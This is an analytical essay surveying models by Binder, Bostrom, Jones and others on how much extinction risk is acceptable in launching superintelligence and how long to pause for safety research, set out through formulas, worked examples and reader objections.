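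How long humanity should wait depends heavily on how the risk falls over time. If research cuts the risk by a steady one percentage point a year, each year of waiting gains more than a background hazard of 0.09 per cent takes away, so humanity should wait the full fifty years until the risk is gone. If research instead removes a fiftieth of the remaining risk each year, the first year's cut is also one percentage point, but later cuts shrink, and humanity should launch after about 120 years, when the risk reaches 4.3 per cent. Early progress would look much the same in both cases.

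Research might also be unable to reduce launch risk below some floor f, in which case the limit becomes (h + kf)/(h + k). With h at 0.1 per cent, k at 10 per cent and a floor of 5 per cent, humanity should launch once the risk falls to 5.9 per cent. If progress has ended for good, Binder's rule is to launch at once, even at a risk of 40 per cent, because waiting only adds danger.

Nobody is likely to know that progress has ended for good, though, and a launch can't be undone. Suppose launch risk is stuck at 20 per cent, but there is a 10 per cent chance that within twenty years someone will find a method that cuts it to 2 per cent. At a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, waiting twenty years removes about 2 per cent of the chance of success. The possible discovery raises the average chance of a successful launch from 80 to 81.8 per cent, so the overall chance of success is 80.2 per cent with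 waiting and 80 per cent without. Economists would call the difference option value. A company with the right to drill for oil may wait for the same reason when it doesn't know what the price will be.

The most recent question about the rate of safety progress is how much AI will increase it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, so automating their work would help a great deal, but that even AI researchers need time. In Binder's formula, if faster research raised k from 10 to 100 per cent a year while h stayed at 0.1 per cent, the launch limit would fall from 1 to 0.1 per cent, and the wait to reach it from 20 per cent would fall from thirty years to about five. Faster safety research is therefore a reason to require more safety before launch and to expect it sooner.

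In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, gives an example with even faster progress. At full speed, AI takes eighteen months to go from automating all coding to outperforming the top human experts at nearly everything. The chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period is 75 per cent, and regulation based on independent risk assessments lowers it to about 40 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treated the regulation as a twelve-month pause at the start and calculated that, to lower the risk that much, each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger, or about 64 per cent over the year.

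Gan also points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow improvements in AI's abilities so that risk prevention can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his belief that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. This implies a high k, but Amodei doesn't put a number on it.

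A longtermist doesn't need such fast progress to support a ten-year delay. The AI Futures Project recommends one in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan includes slower research, more openness from AI companies and a wider spread of power among companies and countries. At a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, waiting ten years takes away 1 per cent of the chance of success. If launch risk in 2030 would be 20 per cent, the delay makes up for that loss by lowering the risk to 19.2 per cent.

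### The danger from AI that already exists

Binder treats superintelligence as a single system that humanity either has launched or hasn't. In practice, companies would run very capable AIs during a pause, and those AIs might get out of control. Gan's scenario includes this danger, with the weakest of these AIs carrying a 0.24 per cent risk of catastrophe each month, or nearly 3 per cent a year. That is far more than the extinction risks that Ord lists for nuclear war or pandemics.

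Even so, an early pause is worthwhile in the scenario, because most of the danger still lies ahead and a month's research reduces all of it. At the usual level of safety spending, pausing stops being worthwhile after about sixteen of the eighteen months. By then, the AI in use is dangerous enough that pausing exposes people to a lot of risk, and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer.

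The AI Futures Project would rather gain time late, when smarter AIs can help with alignment and government. Gan tested this idea by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the eighteen months. Pausing at the start was still best unless half of the early safety knowledge also became useless for later systems, in which case the best date was about nine months in. The best date therefore depends on whether methods that work on today's AIs will also work on much more capable ones.

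Gan's scenario also differs from Binder's model in when a pause should end. Safety research makes the existing AI safer as well as the next one, so the danger of waiting falls along with the danger of going on. A pause worth starting is then worth continuing for as long as possible. Competition ends the pause, since the AI Futures Project thinks a rival country could catch up in about a year if the leader stopped.

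Competition can lead a longtermist to accept a risk far above Binder's limit. Suppose launch risk is 20 per cent now and will be 18 per cent in a year, when a less careful rival will launch at 30 per cent unless someone else launches first. If no agreement with the rival is possible, the leader's best choice is to use the year and launch at 18 per cent. Tan's *The Suicide Region* starts from the same conflict. The standard theory of investment under uncertainty implies that countries should hold back from a technology this unpredictable, but the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that it could end in global catastrophe. Tan attributes this to a race in which each side fears coming second.

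### What if humanity never launches?

A pause could also become permanent. Superintelligence might be the only way to achieve most of what humanity could. If so, giving it up permanently would be an existential catastrophe under Greaves's definition, even if nobody died. Soares considers it critically important to build superintelligence eventually, because the universe's resources will be used better if more good thinking goes into using them. One forum commentator compared never building it to never defeating death, poverty or scarcity. Another thought a permanent ban would be politically easier than a pause that ends once alignment is solved, which suggests that a temporary ban might easily become permanent.

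Binder's rule can include this possibility. Suppose that each year of a pause carries a 0.5 per cent chance that the world gives up superintelligence for good. If that would be as bad as extinction, this chance adds to the background hazard, and the launch limit rises from 1 to 5.7 per cent. If humanity could still have a future half as good, the limit rises to 3.3 per cent. On these assumptions, a longtermist would have more to fear from the world giving up superintelligence for good than from pandemics and nuclear war during the pause.

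However, a future without superintelligence might be nearly as good as one with it. In Binder's model it is worthless, because a constant hazard eventually kills everyone and any gamble is better than certain death. But that could take a very long time. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* finds that a cosmic accident is highly unlikely to destroy life on Earth within the next billion years. At Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural risks, humanity would last a million years on average. If people could reduce the dangers of their own making to that level, and could settle space without superintelligence, they might lose little by never building it. The break-even risk for a launch would then be very low, no matter how fast safety improved.

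### Better and worse endings

Binder's model has only two outcomes, full success and extinction. A failed launch could be worse than extinction if it led to suffering on a vast scale. It could also be better than extinction if AI successors matter morally, as Barnett argues in *The standard case for delaying AI*. To include both possibilities, let a successful launch be worth 1, extinction 0 and a failed launch *a*. The limit is then Binder's *h*/(*h* + *k*) divided by 1 − *a*.

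Suppose Binder's own limit is 1 per cent. The limit falls to 0.5 per cent if a failed launch would be as bad as a successful one would be good (a = −1), and to 0.1 per cent if it would be nine times as bad. It rises to 2 per cent if AI successors would be worth half as much as a flourishing human future. Some people think the very bad outcomes are unlikely because they would need an AI aligned well enough to keep people around but not well enough to treat them properly. Others would still count them, since even a small chance of something so bad can change the average a good deal. If these outcomes make failure worse than extinction on average, Binder's conclusion that humanity should eventually launch however dangerous it is no longer holds. When failure is nine times as bad as success is good, for example, launching is worse than extinction if the risk can't be brought below 10 per cent.

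Success might also be worth less than the model assumes. A reader of McAleese questioned why an aligned superintelligence would remove every other existential risk. If it removed only half of the background hazard, and life was equally good before and after the launch, the limit would be half as high. People who doubt that superintelligence could protect us therefore have reason to wait longer.

The value of success may also change during a long wait. If each year brought cultural or political decline that made the eventual future 0.2 per cent worse, this would be like adding 0.2 percentage points to the background hazard, and the 1 per cent limit would rise to 2.9 per cent. McAleese worries that war or a worsening climate could damage cooperation in this way. But he also suggests that later generations might be wiser, perhaps with the help of genetic engineering, and so better able to manage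 the launch. If each year made the future 0.1 per cent better, this would cancel out a hazard of 0.1 per cent. A longtermist should then wait as long as research could lower launch risk at all.

Waiting to become wiser can mean missing opportunities, though. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out. Two countries that might each end up in the lead could both gain from promising to share power. Once one of them knows it will win, it has little reason to make that promise.

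### If a method gives even odds, is safety close?

Binder's limits are mostly far below the 50 per cent chance of mass death at which Soares would call an AI safe. But Soares was arguing that anyone who could achieve those odds with a powerful AI could probably do much better soon afterwards, not that they should launch at those odds.

Soares draws a comparison with an unreliable calculation that gives the right answer 51 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority answer will be right about 74 per cent of the time after 1,001 runs and nearly 98 per cent of the time after 10,001. The hard part is doing better than chance. Similarly, he thinks that an AI that meets his definition must either be too weak to be of much use or come from people who have solved most of the alignment problem. He doesn't expect anyone to prove that such a system is safe, and thinks that trying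 to do so isn't very fruitful.

If Soares is right, longtermists should insist on near-certainty. Suppose that once launch risk had fallen to 50 per cent, further work halved it every year. Six more years would bring it below 1 per cent. A background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year would reduce the chance of success by only about 0.6 per cent over that time, so launching at even odds would be a great waste.

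But the comparison is weak because people can repeat a calculation and take the most common answer, whereas they may get only one chance to launch an advanced AI. The errors also wouldn't be independent if they all came from the same misunderstanding. When researchers give a method even odds because they don't know whether its central idea is correct, ten thousand copies of the resulting AI would all succeed or all fail.

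Soares has also given a reason to expect slower progress. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* argues that many separate things have to go right for humanity to survive, including some that depend on the world rather than the AI. If there were ten, all independent, and each had a 93.3 per cent chance of going right, the chance of all ten going right would be about 50 per cent. To raise that to 99 per cent, each would need a 99.9 per cent chance. If one of the ten were political and its chance stayed at 80 per cent, no improvement in alignment methods could raise the overall chance above 80 per cent.

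Soares's argument is most convincing when researchers understand why a method fails and can fix one fault after another. When they don't know whether a method works at all, further research may only tell them whether it does. That would still be worth waiting for, because they could launch if the method works and look for another if it doesn't.

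## How much risk is acceptable if only people alive today count?

A longtermist can accept a wait of decades because extinction from other causes is unlikely in any one year. But about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age, and a superintelligence that could cure both would come too late for anyone who died during the wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates how much risk people alive today should accept if only their own interests count.

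Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that a person can stay safe by refusing to play roulette, but humanity has no such option. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery instead. This comparison also applies to when to build it, since a patient might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon but could die before one arrives.

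### Launching now or never

The simplest of his models offers two choices, launching at once or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left (world life expectancy is 73 and the median age is a little over 30). With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average, until an accident or something else killed them. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it lengthens the average remaining life when

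(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97 per cent. It is again the crude test for launching, with S at 40 and G at 1,400.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good. According to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, Bostrom said in November 2026 that 1,200 to 1,400 years might be a conservative lower bound, but he has no clinical evidence that people could live that long.

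The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. Some readers expected the rich to keep it for themselves. If one person in a hundred received it and the rest lived as before, the average would rise only from 40 to about 54 years, and the break-even risk would be 25 per cent. Another reader feared something worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI. If a failed launch would harm people as much as a successful one would benefit them, the break-even risk would be 49 per cent.

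Some reports have treated 97 per cent as a risk that Bostrom approves of. *'Todos morrem mesmo'* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, calls a launch that destroys humanity 96 times out of 100 mathematically justifiable under his logic. Bostrom told a reader that it could be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable, because the model shows only that life expectancy would rise. At a risk of 96 per cent, the average remaining life would be 56 years, but everyone would probably die at once, with a one in 25 chance of living for many centuries.

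Even a modest preference for earlier benefits lowers the 97 per cent figure sharply. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 40 years are worth about 18 and 1,400 years only about 33, so the break-even risk falls to 44 per cent. The 97 per cent also covers only the risk that everyone dies. Bostrom thinks the tolerable chance of building a misaligned superintelligence could be higher still, since such a system might leave some people alive.

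### Choosing a date

In practice people can also launch later, when further research has made it safer. Bostrom's timing model has four ingredients. Before the launch, people die at a yearly rate m₀ of 2.5 per cent (one divided by 40 years). After a successful launch, they die at a rate m₁ of 0.07 per cent. Launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, which is 0.105 when safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk each year. Someone alive today can then expect to live for

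(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years if the launch happens after t years. The first term is the time people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that success would bring. The total is highest when

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Suppose launch risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. Launching at once gives people an average of 700 more years of life. Waiting a year lowers the risk by five percentage points, which adds 70 years to that average. But 2.5 per cent of people die during the year, each losing an even chance of another 1,400 years. This takes 17.5 years off the average, so the wait is still clearly worthwhile. As the risk falls, each further year of research removes less of it, and each person who dies waiting loses a better chance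 of a long life. The gain and the loss are equal after 9.4 years, when launch risk is 19 per cent and the average is 910 years. Waiting 20 years would cut the risk to 6 per cent, but the average would drop to 813 years because 39 per cent of people alive today would already have died.

The launch risk at the best date is

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The initial risk does not appear in this formula. At 10 per cent annual progress, people should launch when the risk falls to 19 per cent, whether it starts at 50 or 95 per cent, though getting there from 95 per cent takes 15.5 years. If the risk starts below 19 per cent, they should launch at once.

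Very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch. If research removes 90 per cent of the risk each year, less than two years is enough. If it removes only 1 per cent a year, people should launch at any risk below 69 per cent, since they would gain so little by waiting. The longest waits combine slow progress with a very high initial risk. Starting from 95 per cent with progress of 1 per cent a year, the formula gives 31 years. (The paper's own table has 14.3, which a reader who rebuilt the model identified as a mistake.)

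Running the model again each year would keep producing the same recommended wait only if the risk stayed the same. Another reader worried that if the model recommends a three-year wait today, people might run it again next year and get three more years. In the worked case, the risk has fallen to 45 per cent after one year, and the formula then recommends waiting a further 8.4 years, so the launch date doesn't change.

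### The same rule with a different hazard

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the longtermist rule is to launch when risk falls to h/(h + k), where h is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes and k is the rate of safety progress. Bostrom's rule has almost the same form, but uses ordinary mortality instead of extinction. Its small extra term, m₁, accounts for the year of life people enjoy while waiting. That year is worth only 1/1,400 of what a successful launch would bring.

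The two views therefore differ mainly in which hazard we face while waiting. The table compares three launch dates, with launch risk starting at 50 per cent and falling by 10 per cent a year. The comparison uses an ordinary mortality rate of 2.5 per cent a year and an extinction hazard of 0.1 per cent a year.

| Launch date | Launch risk | People alive today who die while waiting | Their average remaining life | Chance that humanity survives |
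|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | None | 700 years | 50% |
| After 9 years (best for people alive today) | 19% | 21% | 910 years | 81% |
| After 38 years (best for a longtermist) | 0.9% | 61% | 565 years | 95% |

Choosing the longtermist's date over the earlier one would shorten the expected remaining life of people alive today by 38 per cent, but raise humanity's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points.

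Faster safety progress would narrow the disagreement. If research removed 90 per cent of the risk each year, people who count only the living would wait 1.7 years and launch at a risk of about 1 per cent, while longtermists would wait 3.1 years and launch at 0.04 per cent. Both would then meet or come close to the near-certainty standard, and their launch dates would be less than a year and a half apart.

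The model's mortality rate of 2.5 per cent a year overstates the deaths during a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year, less than a third of the model's rate. The rate among people now alive will climb as they age, which is why they have only about 40 years left on average. If it stayed at 0.75 per cent, the best wait under the same rule would be 20 years, when launch risk would be 6 per cent. Because the mortality rate starts at 0.75 per cent and later rises past 2.5 per cent, the best wait in the worked case is between 9 and 20 years.

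Medicine could also lower the death rate without superintelligence. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, when the risk would be minimal and most of them could still expect to be alive. A reader complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it would change his conclusions more than many of the things he models in detail. Replying to a similar point, Bostrom said longevity research had been slow so far, but AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Other readers suggested freezing people when they die so that a later superintelligence might revive them. Bostrom thought current methods might already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them.

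### Impatience, better lives and caution

A preference for earlier benefits can either delay the best launch date or bring it forward. In the worked case, discounting by 3 per cent a year lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because most of the extra centuries of life come so late that they count for little. But superintelligence might also make life better, and people who discount the future would want that improvement sooner. If life after a successful launch were twice as good, discounting would shorten the best wait from 9.2 to 6.7 years.

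Even if the future would be infinitely good, people would still want the best possible chance of reaching it. At 10 per cent progress and a 3 per cent discount rate, the launch limit therefore never rises above 34 per cent.

Bostrom also observes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He therefore treats extra years as worth less to people who already have many, using a typical figure from research on health decisions. By that measure, 1,400 years are about 14 times as good as 40, instead of 35 times. Adding this adjustment to the version with discounting and better lives lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and launch risk at that date is 21 per cent.

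This caution is still fairly mild. Someone with 40 years left and the same attitude would refuse the coin toss for another 80 years of life but accept it for 105. People who would turn down both should wait longer than the model implies.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Assuming the same safety progress as in the worked case and no discounting, someone with 10 years left to live should want a launch within four months, at a risk of 48 per cent. Someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait nearly 13 years, until the risk is 13 per cent. People whose lives are going badly have less to lose, so they too should generally prefer an earlier date.

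Many ethical theories give extra weight to the interests of the worse off. Bostrom argues that this favors an earlier launch, since the old, the ill and the poor have the most to gain from it and the least time to wait. The opposite would follow if about 70 years were a full life and later years added little, because the old would then gain little from a successful launch and the young would lose the most from a failed one. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people who find it plausible are imagining the illness and loneliness that often come with old age now. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

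### Why hurry first and pause later?

The models so far assume that humanity could launch a superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions in his later models. Until someone builds AGI, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it in confinement and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom therefore expects safety to improve very fast at first, then much more slowly once the easy improvements run out.

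In one scenario, launch risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for just under four months after AGI arrives, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which lasts until the fast progress ends and brings the risk down to 26 per cent. If the death rate fell to its post-launch level as soon as AGI arrived, the best pause would be 6.3 years. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in the death rate is more likely than a sudden fall, since near-AGI systems could spread biological weapons or provoke a war, while new medicines take years to test and distribute.

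The same pattern of progress gives people a reason to reach AGI sooner. Suppose AGI is 20 years away, launching it today would carry a 20 per cent risk, and research will lower that risk by 5 per cent a year in the meantime. If nobody can speed up development, the best plan in the model is to pause for just under four months when AGI arrives and launch at a risk of 5 per cent. If people could have AGI immediately, the best plan would be to take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch at 10 per cent, accepting twice the risk to launch 19 years earlier.

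This result assumes that the only downside of hurrying is less research time. If a race made developers careless, or left nobody able to pause at the end, the case for speed would be much weaker. Bostrom admits that a company needs a lead over its competitors to make time for extra safety work, and that current leads last a few months.

Developers could use safety tests, rather than a fixed date, to decide when to launch. In Bostrom's version, when AGI arrives nobody knows how risky the system is, and seven levels from 1 to 99 per cent are equally likely. Each time research cuts the risk by another fifth, developers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20 per cent risk passes four times out of five. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system, but they hardly distinguish a risk of 10 per cent from one of 20.

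In the scenario with the 1.3-year pause, the average wait under the best policy is 1.4 years if the initial risk was really 1 per cent and 8.9 years if it was 99 per cent. Compared with the best fixed pause for someone who doesn't know the risk, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average launch risk from 23 to 21 per cent. When progress in the middle years is faster, testing instead shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average launch risk from 15 to 17 per cent. Testing makes people better off in both cases, but only if those in charge are willing to delay the launch after a failed test.

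Bostrom summarizes his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that he would move quickly to AGI and then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully. He denies that the models support any particular policy, partly because a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. In *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) was blunter in the heading to his summary of the paper, writing that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it".

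### Do living people care only about themselves?

One reader, Jan Kulveit, objected that ordinary people want things that a count of life-years leaves out. They want happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that its implications are worth knowing because it may be part of a more plausible ethics. He added that concern for children favours waiting while concern for parents favours hurrying, and that the two may roughly cancel out.

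That reply deals with concern for family better than with the wish for humanity to continue. Parents and children are both alive now, so their interests can conflict, but people who want there to be future generations have no matching reason to hurry. Another critic imagined everyone becoming infertile but living happily until they died. The critic thought practically any politician would call this a catastrophe, although the people then alive would lose little of the well-being that Bostrom counts.

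The reader who rebuilt the model tested how much this concern could matter. When launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best date for people who care only about their own lives is eight months away, and they can expect to live for 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect 1,008. Launch risk would then be 6 per cent, compared with 19 per cent at eight months. The method is crude because it fixes the size of the sacrifice without accounting for whether the extra safety is worth it. Still, it shows that a fairly small concern for the future could lengthen the wait by a decade.

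Readers disagreed about how strong that concern is. One cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people asked plainly about human extinction did not find it uniquely bad. Others cited climate policies that cover decades and nuclear waste plans that cover centuries. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones, and often leave the latter with debts. This may show that people care more about the living, but the calculation with a 10 per cent sacrifice requires only that they care somewhat about everyone else.

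In an interview quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, Steven Levy of Wired made a similar objection, that nobody else would ever be born after extinction. Bostrom said this had obviously concerned him, but that in his paper he was asking what would be best for people who exist now. He had originally planned to analyse the best date for reducing existential risk as well, but left that for future work, which he warned "might never get done". Neither that analysis nor a revised version of the paper seems to have appeared by late November 2026.

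### Gambling with everyone's lives

According to a footnote in the paper, launch risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader concluded that killing 97 per cent of people for certain, so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, would give the same average lifespan as a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. Most people would think the first plan monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the gamble, because the survivors could have descendants.

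Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from allowing technology to progress, even when the consequences are the same. He also noted that the first plan leaves some people dead and gives others very long lives, which people who value equality would object to. These are good reasons to reject the plan, but the models include neither a right not to be killed nor a concern for equality. If these considerations can outweigh average lifespan in the first plan, they might also outweigh it in the gamble. The objection also applies at risks well below 97 per cent. If launch risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch under the timing model is when the risk reaches 32 per cent.

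In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he expects that the average person would turn down living to 1,000 if it meant even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He also accuses Bostrom of making it easy to disown the conclusions as the results of only one perspective, while policymakers may take them as advice. Kulveit had raised a similar worry about ignoring the patient's wishes, and Bostrom answered that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. This answer defends doing the calculation but doesn't settle who should decide for humanity, or what they should do if most people say no.

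Another objection is that people could apply the same reasoning repeatedly. Suppose they would accept an extra 1 per cent risk of extinction to get superintelligence a year sooner, because roughly that share of living people would otherwise die during that year. A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that a society that took such a risk every year would probably die out within a century. Earlier generations could also have risked humanity's future for a remote chance of immortality, and we might not be here if they had.

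The usual answer is that superintelligence presents this choice only once. If the launch succeeds, people stop dying so soon and have little reason to gamble again. In the worked case, they accept a total risk of 19 per cent, not a new risk every year. This is a good answer as long as the launch brings long lives. If it kills no one but fails to extend lives, people will face the same calculation with the next dangerous technology.

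People who would trade 1 per cent of risk against each year of delay can still favour waiting. Given their own estimates of the danger, the commenter who gave this answer thought it would probably still make sense to wait about ten years before building vastly superhuman AI. In the meantime, people could use weaker AIs, under close control, to reduce deaths.

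## What do economists' models of growth and extinction say?

Bostrom's timing model mainly counts years of life, but superintelligence might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for that extra wealth. He looks for the choice that maximizes total well-being, as a utilitarian government would.

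### How long should people run a dangerous AI?

In Jones's simplest model, AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year, five times the usual American rate, but each year of use carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. People can switch the AI off whenever they like and keep the wealth they have gained. They should run it until

v = g/δ

where g is the growth rate that AI brings, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times what the average American consumes, so v starts at 6.

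Suppose people are deciding whether to run the AI for one more year, which would make them 10 per cent richer for good but carry a 1 per cent chance of extinction. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption (v = 6), that risk is as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, so the growth is worth the risk. But extra money does less for people who already have plenty, so v rises as they get richer. They should switch the AI off when v reaches 10, because the risk is then as bad as losing 10 per cent of consumption, which cancels the gain.

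How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, written γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so going from $40,000 to $80,000 a year helps as much as going from $80,000 to $160,000. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

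With log utility, v rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times as rich if they survive but carries a one in three chance that everyone dies. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a total risk of 4 per cent. With γ at 3, they should stop after less than two and a half years, at a total risk of 2 per cent.

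If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never switch the AI on at any of these curvatures, because the ratio of growth to risk is then 5 and a year of life is already worth 6. With log utility, doubling the yearly risk therefore changes the best policy from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to never using the AI. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, but he says the range of reasonable estimates surely includes both.

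People with less money should accept more risk. At a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average. Even at a yearly risk of 2 per cent, that person should want the AI to run for more than five years, accepting a total risk of about 10 per cent. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who design AI may also be more willing to take risks than the average person.

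The simplest model overstates the benefit of AI because it assumes the economy doesn't grow when the AI is off. Tom Houlden's post *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), which extends Jones's work, adds ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year. With nearly log utility, the best length of time to run the AI then falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31 to 14 per cent.

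### Why does unlimited wealth change so little?

Jones's second model more closely resembles the launch of a superintelligence. People decide once whether to use AI, and if it is going to kill everyone, it does so immediately. Without AI, the economy grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction at launch that the government in Jones's model would accept. He considers two kinds of success: growth of 10 per cent a year, and a "singularity" that makes everyone infinitely rich at once. For each, he also considers what happens if AI halves the death rate.

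| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 1 or less, well-being has no upper limit, so a chance of infinite wealth is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing. When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, however rich people become. If γ is 2 and the average American's well-being today is 6, the ceiling is 7.

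If people would otherwise stay at 6 for ever, the crude test for launching puts the break-even risk for infinite wealth at 1 − 6/7, or about 14 per cent. Ordinary growth halves this to 7.1 per cent, because it would carry people most of the way to the ceiling anyway. The break-even risk for growth of 10 per cent a year is not much lower, because such growth gets people there only a little later than infinite wealth would.

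However, the ceiling might rise. Houlden cites an objection from the economist Philip Trammell that new products make life better than any amount of money could have made it before. A king with unlimited gold a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the limit for infinite wealth would rise from 7.1 to about 19 per cent.

Jones also assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises economists for assuming this harm without asking what incentives such a system would have to help or hurt people. If half of misaligned systems killed everyone and the other half left life as it was, the highest acceptable chance of misalignment would rise from Jones's 4.9 per cent to 9.3 per cent, but the acceptable chance of extinction would hardly change.

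Longer lives have a much larger effect than wealth because the ceiling doesn't limit them. Jones's model discounts future well-being by 2 per cent a year, with 1 per cent for deaths and 1 per cent for impatience after allowing for births. A steady level of well-being is therefore worth 1/0.02, or 50, years of that well-being. If AI halves the death rate, the discount rate falls to 1.5 per cent and the same level is worth 67 years. That would justify a risk of 1 − 50/67, or 25 per cent, even if nobody became richer. This is why the limits in the table are all above 25 per cent when AI halves deaths.

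### Should longtermists gamble more, or less?

Jones then reduces the discount rate, as a longtermist would. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero. After two centuries of ordinary growth at 2 per cent, people would be 55 times as rich as today and, at a curvature of 2, their utility would be within 0.3 per cent of its ceiling. Infinite wealth would get them to the ceiling sooner, but a head start of a few centuries adds almost nothing to the value of an endless future. Bostrom's argument about settling space has the same structure.

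If AI also halves the death rate, the result reverses. Jones lowers the discount rate so that future well-being loses value at 0.55 per cent a year without AI and 0.05 per cent with it. The highest acceptable extinction risk in exchange for infinite wealth is then 91 per cent, whether the curvature is 2 or 3. This limit comes almost entirely from the two rates, since 1/0.0005 is eleven times 1/0.0055, and a future eleven times as valuable justifies a risk of up to 1 − 1/11.

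Most of the added value comes from extra people. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die, the population's annual growth rate is permanently half a percentage point higher. After a thousand years the population would be about 150 times as large as without AI, and the total view counts everyone in it. Jones points out that high limits don't depend on endless population growth. If the same number of people were born each year and AI doubled their lifespans, the population would only double, and a total utilitarian would still accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. The faster growth raises that limit to 91 per cent.

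A longtermist could also accept an extinction risk of about 90 per cent even if superintelligence did not increase the population at any one time. Suppose that the background hazard of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year and a successful superintelligence would cut it to 0.01 per cent. Humanity's expected future would lengthen from 1,000 years to 10,000, which would justify a 90 per cent risk if people had to choose today.

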